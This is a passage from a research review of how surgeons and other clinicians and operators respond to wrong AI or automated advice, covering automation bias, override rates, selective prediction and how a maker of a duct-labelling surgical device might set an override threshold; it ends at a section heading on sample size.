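An early experiment tested surgeons on pituitary surgery, in which they go through the nose to reach a gland beneath the brain. They enter through the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland, which lies between the two carotid arteries. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people at a London hospital (six experts, 12 trainee neurosurgeons and six medical students) to outline the sella on six still images. After a participant drew an outline, the software overlaid its own, and the participant could keep the original or change it.

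Khan and colleagues scored each outline by its overlap with one that specialists had agreed on, where 100% is a perfect match. The average score rose from 70.7% to 77.5% with AI. Students gained the most, from 66.2% to 78.9%, while experts improved only from 73.4% to 74.5%.

These averages include outlines that got worse. After seeing the AI's version, experts improved on 36.1% of the images and did worse on 16.7%. Replacing a better outline with a worse one is roughly what an override test is meant to detect. However, the 16.7% does not distinguish images where the AI's outline was poor from images where it was good and the surgeon adjusted badly. The figures also seem inconsistent, since the experts' scores changed on 19 of 36 images although they altered only 14 outlines.

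Experts left the other 22 outlines unchanged. Khan and colleagues suggest that the experts may have trusted the AI less than the trainees did. Lower trust would be good judgement if the AI's outlines were worse than the experts' own, but a missed opportunity if they were better.

*Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* (Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues, 2026) tested surgeons' decisions as well as anatomical recognition. The 20 surgeons had each assisted in about 100 stomach removals, but half had led three or fewer. The software coloured the pancreas and three nearby blood vessels.

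In the first of two experiments, the surgeons watched a short clip from each of four operations and drew the line along which they would cut the membrane near the pancreas. They then watched the same clip with the AI's colours and drew the line again. Three experts who did not know which lines were drawn with AI rated each line from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). With AI, the odds of an unsafe line, meaning a rating of 1 or 2, fell to a quarter of the odds without it, and the average rating rose by 0.64 points. But every surgeon worked without AI first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the case a second time.

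The second experiment used a crossover design to address this problem. One group watched three recordings without AI and then three others with it, and the other group did the reverse. The surgeons stopped each recording when they were confident they had found the common hepatic artery, which supplies the liver. They were an average of 9.5 seconds faster with AI (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 16.8 seconds). They found the right artery every time, with or without AI, so there were no errors from which to judge over-reliance.

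The overlap between the software's drawing of that artery and an expert's was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for the pancreas. Surgeons evidently benefited even from this rough indication of where to look. Ishibayashi and colleagues did not test whether the surgeons would have noticed if the software had coloured the wrong vessel.

Surgeons also planned operations better with AI in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) review in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Ten chest surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without an AI-built three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy. With the model, they made 41% fewer errors about unusual anatomy and 35% fewer errors in choosing the operation, and they planned 25% faster. These results combine cases where the model was right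 with any where it was wrong.

Surgeons' average accuracy can improve with AI advice whatever their override rate. Suppose surgeons working alone identify a duct correctly in 80% of scenes and the software does so in 90%. If they copied every label without looking, their accuracy would rise by ten percentage points, even though they would never override an incorrect label.

### Recognising real injuries with an overlay

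In the bowel-surgery experiment by Ryu and colleagues, half of the 150 surgeons watched the recordings with EUREKA, commercial software that coloured the ureter or the pancreas. The injuries in the recordings were mistakes the original surgeons had made without advice from the software.

With EUREKA, the share of surgeons who recognized a ureter injury rose from 22.7% to 40.0% in a routine operation and from 28.0% to 50.7% in a difficult one. Far fewer recognized the injury as it happened, even with the AI overlay, which raised that share from 5.3% to 20.0% in the routine operation and from 4.0% to 18.7% in the difficult one.

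For a third injury, to the pancreas, overall recognition was 77.3% with the overlay and 70.7% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Timely recognition was 32.0% in both groups.

Surgeons probably did not detect more of the ureter injuries simply because the overlay made them more suspicious in general. Ryu and colleagues also included two recordings in which nothing had gone wrong. In each, 12.0% of surgeons with the overlay reported an injury or other adverse event, compared with 9.3% in one recording and 20.0% in the other among surgeons without it. In signal detection terms, surgeons with the overlay had more hits without clearly having more false alarms.

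The software made at least one relevant omission: in the routine operation, it coloured part of the ureter but not the burnt segment, from which urine later leaked. Surgeons with the overlay still did better than those without it, possibly because the colour drew their eyes to the right region. But all those with it saw the same incomplete colouring, so the experiment can't show whether the gap falsely reassured some of them.

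The results for experienced surgeons are less clear. About a third of the participants had passed a Japanese certification of skill in keyhole surgery, and Ryu and colleagues analysed them separately:

| Injury | Certified, no overlay | Certified, overlay | Not certified, no overlay | Not certified, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 4 of 26 (15.4%) | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 13 of 49 (26.5%) | 24 of 48 (50.0%) |
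| Ureter, difficult operation | 9 of 26 (34.6%) | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 12 of 49 (24.5%) | 26 of 48 (54.2%) |
| Pancreas | 22 of 26 (84.6%) | 19 of 27 (70.4%) | 31 of 49 (63.3%) | 39 of 48 (81.3%) |

Certified surgeons recognised the pancreatic injury less often with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so it does not establish that AI harms experts. If four more certified surgeons had recognised the injury with the overlay, the gap would have disappeared. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36 percentage points worse with the overlay to 8 points better.

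There is some evidence that the overlay affected the two groups differently in this recording (p = 0.035), but no such evidence for either ureter injury. Ryu and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for later work. They speculate that colours may occasionally distract experienced surgeons or disrupt how they search a picture.

The experiment measured the overlay's average effect on recognition, so even a real decline would not show that certified surgeons had accepted wrong advice. The software coloured the pancreas but did not indicate whether it was injured, and nobody had measured how accurate the colouring was in these recordings.

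Experience may still affect how much users rely on AI. *A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence*, a 2025 commentary on two studies of AI video analysis in surgery, describes results that varied with the users' expertise and the quality of the AI's explanations.

### Judging answers that contain real mistakes

*Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked directly at whether surgeons notice AI errors. Three senior heart surgeons wrote 15 difficult cases, each with a question and a reference answer. Five language models, including GPT-4 and o1, then answered the questions, so the errors were ones the models made rather than ones the researchers planted.

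Five other senior surgeons rated each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as patient safety and whether it would help a decision. They did not know which model had written it. They then saw the reference answer and could change their ratings.

The surgeons changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues call the first figure the overacceptance rate, because the surgeons had first approved something they later rejected. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, the rate was 10.16%.

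One case, about which size of ring to use in repairing a heart valve, shows how a mistake could slip through. The reference answer was 36–38 mm, but four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm and supported it with detailed, orderly reasoning. Across all the answers to this case, surgeons changed 27.2% of their ratings from yes to no. In another case, GPT-4 gave a largely correct analysis but made the dangerous recommendation of a drug that removes fluid from the body when the patient needed more fluid.

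Changing a rating in this way differs from overriding advice, because a surgeon who overrides a wrong label has to find the mistake in the evidence without being shown the answer. Leon and colleagues gave surgeons the answer and then asked them to reconsider their first rating. The surgeons also had no treatment decision to make and no patient who would suffer from a delay. A surgeon could even have changed a rating out of deference to the colleagues who wrote the reference answer. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the AI affected the surgeons' own decisions.

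Subtracting the 7.57% from 100% does not give an override rate either, because its denominator includes ratings of good answers. The patient safety ratings allow a closer comparison. After seeing the reference answers, surgeons rated safety negatively in 49.3% of cases, and in 9.46% of all cases they had changed to that rating from a positive one. About one in five of the final negative ratings had therefore started as positive, and the rest were already negative before the surgeons saw the reference answers.

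Even that comparison assumes that the final rating was correct. Agreement among the five surgeons was 0.08 at first and 0.13 after they saw the reference answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement about what counts as a flaw, it is hard to say how often a surgeon missed one. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that fluent answers can hide serious mistakes from senior surgeons on a first reading. Leivaditis and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, describe it as the first direct evidence from heart and chest surgery on how clinicians and AI work together.

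Researchers have also asked surgeons whether AI errors would matter. Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer*, tested software that colours tissue that surgeons can safely cut through. Ten surgeons compared 50 images with and without the colours, giving 500 ratings. They reported false colouring in 263 ratings, but expected it to affect the operation in only 18 and to have an unacceptable effect in four.

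Many of the errors, such as colour on a metal instrument, were easy to dismiss. The researchers, some of whom work for Anaut, the software's maker, had also excluded images in which blood obscured the tissue or inflammation had altered it. More importantly, the surgeons were looking for errors and had the plain image beside the coloured one. Kumazu and colleagues did not observe whether the same surgeons would notice a wrongly coloured patch while operating.

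### What surgeons miss while following a display

Navigation systems raised similar concerns before the current generation of AI. In *Automation in Surgery*, Manzey, Luz and colleagues (2011) studied how *navigated control* affected performance, workload, the surgeon's awareness of the situation and the learning of surgical skills. Navigated control tracks an instrument continuously and stops it when it comes too close to a structure the surgeon must protect.

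Researchers tested navigated control in simulated mastoidectomies, operations in which a surgeon drills away bone behind the ear. In one experiment, seven experienced surgeons got better results with less physical strain when they used it, but they worked more slowly. These are average effects on the surgeons' work. If the system misjudges the drill's position, it may let the drill run towards a nerve, and testing that danger requires a scenario in which the automatic stop fails.

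In a German survey with the same main title, *Automation in Surgery*, 213 surgeons from 94 hospitals reported comparatively high trust in image-guided navigation and heavy reliance on it.

*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a helpful display could stop surgeons from noticing other things. Failing to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else is called inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and three later ones.

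In the 2013 experiment, 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model of a head. For 15 of them, an augmented-reality display outlined arteries and nerves on the picture. Without telling the participants, the researchers had left a screw in view and placed an optic nerve where it could easily be injured. Participants with the outlines steered more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 without them.

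The later experiments had mixed results. In the table, "overlay" means guidance drawn over the surgeon's view:

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Noticed without overlay | Noticed with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| | Exposed optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon's second experiment | Screw | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| | Exposed optic nerve | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
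| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab at the edge of the picture | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |
| | Stitch near the centre | 22 of 24 | 44 of 49 |

In Dixon's second experiment, the participants without an overlay had the same navigation information on a separate monitor. More of them noticed the screw than participants with the overlay, which suggests that the position of guidance can matter as well as its content. But when Marcus's team gave ten people guidance on a separate screen, only four saw the clip. All of Marcus's participants were medical students or junior doctors with no experience of this kind of camera.

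Hughes-Hallett's team found no clear effect of the overlay among 73 surgeons and surgical trainees, but a large effect of workload. Three of the 39 participants who had to count instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. The team argues that Dixon's participants had more to do when they used the overlay, because they also had to keep the tracking equipment in the camera's line of sight. This extra work, rather than the outlines themselves, would explain why they missed things.

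Hults and colleagues also caution that someone who notices a screw may start looking for other oddities, so only the first discovery is unexpected. They find it unclear which answer counted as noticing, because Dixon's team asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the participant had seen a screw. The groups were also too small to show whether experience helps.

In all four experiments, the guidance could be accurate and still leave a surgeon unaware of a danger. None tested whether surgeons would reject a false outline. The experiments are closest to a silent probe, except that these displays were never meant to flag screws or swabs. For the hypothetical gallbladder device, the equivalent would be a correctly labelled cystic duct with an unlabelled artery lying across it. A test with only wrong duct labels would fail to identify a surgeon who judges the duct well but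 cuts the artery. Hughes-Hallett's result also supports having participants operate, since watching a recording leaves them more attention to spare.

### Supervising robots that act on their own

Surgeons have even less time to override a robot that moves by itself. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon without direct control. About 70% concerned robots that guide the camera, and the rest included robots that hold tissue, help with stitching or suck away blood. Most researchers tested the robots on artificial models.

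The reported benefits are mainly shorter operating times, lower workload and greater comfort. One robot that took over part of the needle handling reduced stitching time by 20%. Another robot removed blood by itself, which made the task less demanding. In a simulation with teams of humans and AI, every team completed the task, and with fewer collisions, when people controlled the grippers and the AI controlled the cutting tool.

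Colan and colleagues summarise 19 studies in which the surgeon worked from a console, but none of the summaries gives the share of robot errors that surgeons stopped in time. Even if they did, results for camera robots would be of little help to a manufacturer in predicting how often surgeons would stop the errors of a robot that handles tissue. A badly aimed camera gives the surgeon a poor view, which is usually obvious and easy to correct, whereas a robot that pulls too hard on tissue can tear it before the surgeon reacts.

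Leivaditis and colleagues argue that, as AI moves from showing anatomy to recommending or carrying out actions, the key safety measure becomes *recoverability*. This means a person's ability to recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm is permanent. A manufacturer could measure this by programming a wrong movement into a simulated operation.

### The missing experiment

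None of these experiments reports an override rate or compares one with a threshold set in advance. A manufacturer that requires 90% of surgeons to reject a false label therefore has no published surgical result to compare with its own.

The reviews cover much of the literature. Leivaditis and colleagues relied mostly on PubMed, the main index of medical research. Colan and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and the engineering library IEEE Xplore, while Hults and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and the psychology database PsycInfo up to October 2022. But none of the three teams set out to find tests of overriding, and they looked mainly at published papers. They could easily have missed a manufacturer's test described only in an FDA public device summary or kept in the company's files, so the gap in the journals does not prove that no manufacturer has run one.

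Researchers could get a partial answer from data they already have. Khan's participants drew an outline before and after seeing the AI's version. Scoring each AI outline against the agreed anatomy would show how often surgeons abandoned an outline that was better than the AI's. Ishibayashi's incision lines would allow a similar analysis if experts also judged where the colours were misleading. But the surgeons marked still images from six operations in one experiment and four in the other, too few operations to include many of the mistakes such software makes.

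## What have experiments with other clinicians and operators found?

Researchers in aviation and medicine have deliberately given people wrong automated advice and recorded how they responded. Such experiments appear to be missing in surgery. Wrong advice usually made people perform worse, and it affected experts too. Experience, time pressure and the design of the display can all change the size of the effect, but no remedy has worked consistently.

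### Pilots and simulated flights

In the best-known experiment, pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An electronic checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist.

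Jovchevski and colleagues do not give the number of pilots, which greatly affects how reliable the percentages are. If each group had contained only four crews, for example, the whole difference would amount to two crews. The experiment shows that trained pilots can follow a wrong instruction when their own instruments contradict it, but it provides a poor estimate of how often they would.

In a simulation reported in *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one, and crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that crews gather less information when a procedure becomes more automatic, whether because they know it by heart or because the checklist shows the state of the aircraft. A surgeon who reads the anatomy from a coloured outline instead of from the tissue would likewise be letting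 an aid replace direct inspection.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a later experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid gave a wrong instruction six times and failed to announce six of the 100 events. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

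Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an override rate of about 35%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Students with the aid also missed far more of the six events it did not announce, an average of 2.44 (41%) compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7, so a maker who looked only at the total would not have seen the problem.

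These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% on average when it was right 94% of the time, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A surgeon who correctly describes a device's error rate in an interview may therefore still clip the wrong duct when the device outlines it.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the advice without consulting readily available evidence. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and defers to the system anyway. Some experiments suggest that people may also look at the evidence but not take it in. The distinction helps a maker choose a remedy. A thinner outline might help surgeons who never look at the junction of the ducts, but it would do little for those who look and still defer to the software.

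Interviews may not reveal which of these occurred. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights with similar automation failures. When the pilots described how they made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A surgeon in a debriefing could likewise sincerely report seeing the outlined duct run into the gallbladder. Testers should check such statements against the recording, which shows whether the surgeon ever exposed that part of the duct.

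### Doctors and nurses given wrong advice

In medicine, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) combined the results of four studies and found that incorrect decision support raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no decision support. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone made the wrong choice in 10% of cases, they would make it in about 12.6% with wrong advice. Four studies are a small base for a general estimate, particularly as research in this area covers tasks as different as reading heart tracings and administering drugs.

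According to *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots. These clinicians overrode most of the wrong readings, unlike the students in Skitka's flight task.

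The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested. After the first ten mammograms, for which every suggestion was correct, they read 40 more, and 12 of those suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

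| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so how much the inexperienced radiologists depended on the advice became clear only when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when given wrong suggestions.

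The right-hand column may understate the override rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose a wrong one. The fall from one column to the other combines the help of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. To isolate the harm, the researchers would have needed ratings of the same mammograms without any suggestion.

The experiment also differed from practice in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more than with a system in clinical use, so the radiologists may have been warier than usual. But they might have checked more carefully if a patient had depended on their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not use its percentages as estimates for routine screening.

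The same review describes an eye-tracking study, probably Chen's mammography experiment, in which ten readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. The study had few readers and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but Skitka's students responded to missing prompts in much the same way.

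Wrong advice can have a subtler effect when the answer is a number. The 7% rate of automation bias among the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues is close to the 6 to 11% in earlier medical studies, but it counts only correct estimates that became wrong. An estimate can also move part of the way towards the advice. Psychologists call this *anchoring* and often measure it with the weight of advice:

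> Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 45%. The pathologist has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points towards the AI's figure, so the weight is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did.

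Giving advice about half the weight is often sensible when the advice is independent and well founded, and the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Partial adjustment becomes dangerous when the advice is badly wrong, because the final answer can end up halfway between a good estimate and a bad one. In surgery, this could happen with the position of a landmark on a joint-replacement plan or the edge of a "safe" area. Choosing which of two ducts to clip is different, because a surgeon cannot put the clip halfway between them.

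At Ohio State University, Morey, Rayo and Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. Depending on the case, they saw an AI's percentage prediction, AI notes pointing to relevant data, both or neither. Ohio State University reports that more accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, and that the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These figures describe changes on a scale of concern, so they cannot be converted into an override rate. Because only 12 participants were licensed nurses, the experiment provides much stronger evidence about students than about experienced staff.

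Language models can also mislead doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For about half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because the physicians chose when to consult the model, the trial measured the effect of access to flawed advice, which is probably smaller than the effect of flawed advice that is always on the screen.

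Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial in the same review, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and randomly chose some to have access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but they did not test either explanation. If dismissal was the cause, urging these physicians to be more sceptical would have made the problem worse.

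*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept plausible advice when the answer is uncertain.

### Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong

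One apparent remedy is for the software to give no advice when it is unsure, which engineers call *selective prediction* or abstention. They often estimate its benefits by assuming that when the software abstains, people decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

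The clinicians chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician completed three cases without AI, then six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each condition. In three of those six cases, the researchers had marked at least one prediction as potentially harmful.

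The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the AI hid the potentially harmful ones and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld. For the conditions concerned, the results were as follows:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
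|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but did not reduce the extra undertreatment. Clinicians whose AI abstained left out needed treatments about as often as those who saw wrong predictions, and significantly more often than those without AI.

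The apparent gain in accuracy from 50% to 55% when the predictions were hidden is less certain, because Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with the cases without AI and did not report a direct test between the two groups. The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant.

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the undertreatment. Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still shown may have drawn their attention to other conditions. An earlier experiment on a conservation task, in which the AI showed either all its output or none, found that abstaining reduced the harm from wrong advice. That result fits the second explanation, although the tasks were very different.

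The shortened risk analysis for the gallbladder device lists "no outline when the software is uncertain" as a risk control. Given the results of Jabbour's experiment, the maker should not assume that surgeons will then behave as they would without the device. The danger is probably greater for software that colours several structures, because a surgeon might mistake an uncoloured artery for harmless tissue. A maker can test this by adding scenes in which the device shows no outline and comparing the results with those of the group without AI.

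### Experience, time pressure and the display

More experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better, as the more experienced radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment. In Jabbour's study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed significantly and treated the comparison as exploratory.

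Familiarity with AI may also help. When the AI abstained, clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice left out needed treatments 13 percentage points more often than without AI, compared with two points for those who had used one. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their familiarity may not explain the difference.

Jovchevski and colleagues note a counterexample from aviation, a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Years of work with reliable equipment could teach people to stop looking for problems that the equipment normally reports. A maker therefore can't assume that a specialist will do better than a trainee when a danger alert fails, even if specialists are better at rejecting a false label.

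Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. A surgeon who says she felt sure of the duct could therefore have trusted her own reading of the tissue or been reassured by the AI's label.

Time pressure increased reliance on the AI in the pathology experiment. It also increased the influence of the AI's figure on the experts' final estimates, although their own earlier judgements still had slightly more influence. Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. People in a hurry may accept advice to save effort, or may ignore it because reading it takes time. An outline drawn on the tissue takes no time to read,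 so surgeons in a hurry seem more likely to accept the gallbladder device's advice than to ignore it.

People do not always rely more on an aid when problems are harder. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an imperfect adviser. The students followed its recommendations less often on difficult problems, where it made more mistakes and they trusted it less. However, they saw a score after each manoeuvre and could learn where the adviser failed, whereas a surgeon who clips the wrong duct may not find out until days later.

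Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, cite a similar finding for clinical AI, where prescriptive advice biased decisions more than a description of the likely outcome. The label "cystic duct" describes anatomy, but in an operation to cut that duct it also indicates where to put the clip. A message such as "cut here" would presumably be harder to reject.

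In the Ohio State experiment, the AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar. Participants followed the prediction even when the notes beside it pointed to data that did not support it, and Rayo said that the bar "swept everything else away". A bold, simple signal can evidently lead people to disregard more useful information on the same screen.

### Explanations, training and deciding first

Designers often add explanations in the hope that users will recognise when the advice is wrong. The notes in the Ohio State experiment had very little influence on participants' concern. Hussain and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, correct or not.

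Explaining how a system works before people use it may help more. In Pharmer and colleagues' first ship experiment, 72 students learned beforehand which factors the adviser used, including the rule that a ship should normally pass behind the other vessel. They complied more often than students in a previous experiment, who followed an 87% reliable adviser only 71% of the time, and they kept their ships further apart. In the second experiment, showing the adviser's confidence beside each recommendation did not help.

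The improvement after the advance explanation is not evidence that people caught more errors. The adviser was right in 28 of the 32 situations that required a turn, so students could do better by following it more often. The researchers had also changed the adviser to account for the passing rule, which could have made its recommendations easier to accept even without the explanation. For the gallbladder device, a similar explanation might reduce false overrides without making surgeons better at rejecting a false outline.

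Hussain and colleagues asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 hypothetical patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, then an AI model's prediction for the individual patient, and later details of the model's training and validation. When the prediction conflicted with the trial results, most physicians switched to the treatment the model favoured, often before seeing any of those details. After reading these details, they rated the model as more reliable, but most could not describe how it had been validated.

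The model in that experiment may have been right, since a prediction made for an individual may suit an unusual patient better than a trial average. The switches are therefore evidence that the physicians were willing to follow AI, but not that they failed to override incorrect advice.

In the same experiment, physicians recorded a treatment choice before seeing the model's prediction, and most still changed it afterward. Some researchers recommend this sequence because it forces people to think about the case first. But self-anchoring, the reluctance to change a first answer, can preserve wrong answers as well as right ones. None of these experiments directly compared deciding before seeing the advice with deciding after.

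All 44 physicians in the trial with planted language-model errors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but the errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether physicians without the course would have done worse.

Experiments in aviation suggest that the effect of training on automation bias depends on what the training covers. Student and professional crews still showed automation bias after explicit training in verifying the automation, but training about automation bias itself, and the errors it causes, reduced omission errors among students. To rely on similar training, the maker of the gallbladder device has to give it to every buyer and show that it works on surgeons.

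### What carries over to surgery?

Skilled people sometimes follow wrong advice when evidence against it is available, and they may stop looking for dangers that a system usually reports. This general finding should apply to surgeons, but the percentages are much less likely to, because surgery differs from the tasks in these experiments in ways that could raise or lower the override rate.

Surgeons act continuously, unlike radiologists, who give one answer for each image. An outline on the wrong duct may stay on the screen for several minutes while the tissue moves and opens up beneath it. The surgeon then has repeated chances to notice the mismatch, but is also busy handling instruments. Skitka's flight task resembles surgery more closely than the medical experiments do, because students had to keep steering while they monitored the gauges. Their high rate of missed events is another reason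 to test danger alerts while surgeons are operating.

Cutting a duct is also irreversible, while most participants in these experiments could give a wrong answer without harming anyone. Surgeons may check more carefully because they know a mistake could harm the patient. A study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers only partly supports this. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Careful people may simply feel more accountable, in which case reminding surgeons that they are responsible for the patient would not make careless ones check the duct.

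Evidence that a label is wrong is harder to obtain in surgery. Skitka's students could find the correct information by glancing at another part of the screen, and the radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them. A surgeon may have to dissect for several minutes to expose the junction of the ducts, which carries its own risks. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they complied when contradictory information was easy to reach, but attention and effort mattered more when it was harder to obtain.

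Surgeons might therefore override the gallbladder device less often than the radiologists overrode their AI, even if they trust it no more, because checking takes more work. The critical view of safety has the opposite effect, since it requires surgeons to expose the anatomy regardless of the label. A maker could measure the net effect by recording how much dissection it takes to disprove each false label and reporting the override rate separately for easy and difficult checks.

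Most of these experiments tested people alone, but an assistant, a nurse and often a trainee watch the same operation as the surgeon. A second person does not necessarily prevent automation bias, which persisted in crews of two in the aviation experiments. An assistant looking at the same monitor sees the same AI outline and may agree with the surgeon because of it. That agreement could make the surgeon even less likely to look again, since wrong advice from a human expert can mislead physicians about as much as wrong advice from an AI. An assistant who named the duct from the plain camera picture, before seeing the AI's outline, would give the surgeon a more independent opinion.

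## What would meeting a prespecified override threshold show?

The maker of the gallbladder device has to choose and defend its own threshold, because no published experiment establishes an override rate to aim for. If it chooses 90%, it has to fix that number before the test. Otherwise, after seeing a result of 87%, it could easily persuade itself that 85% was always enough. It also has to fix the number of surgeons in advance, or it could keep adding participants and stop when the override rate happened to reach 90%.

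The maker must also decide whether the surgeons in the test have to override at least 90% of the wrong labels, or whether there must be evidence, after allowing for chance, that future users in general would override more than 90%. These requirements are very different in a test with a few dozen surgeons.

### What a small sample can support

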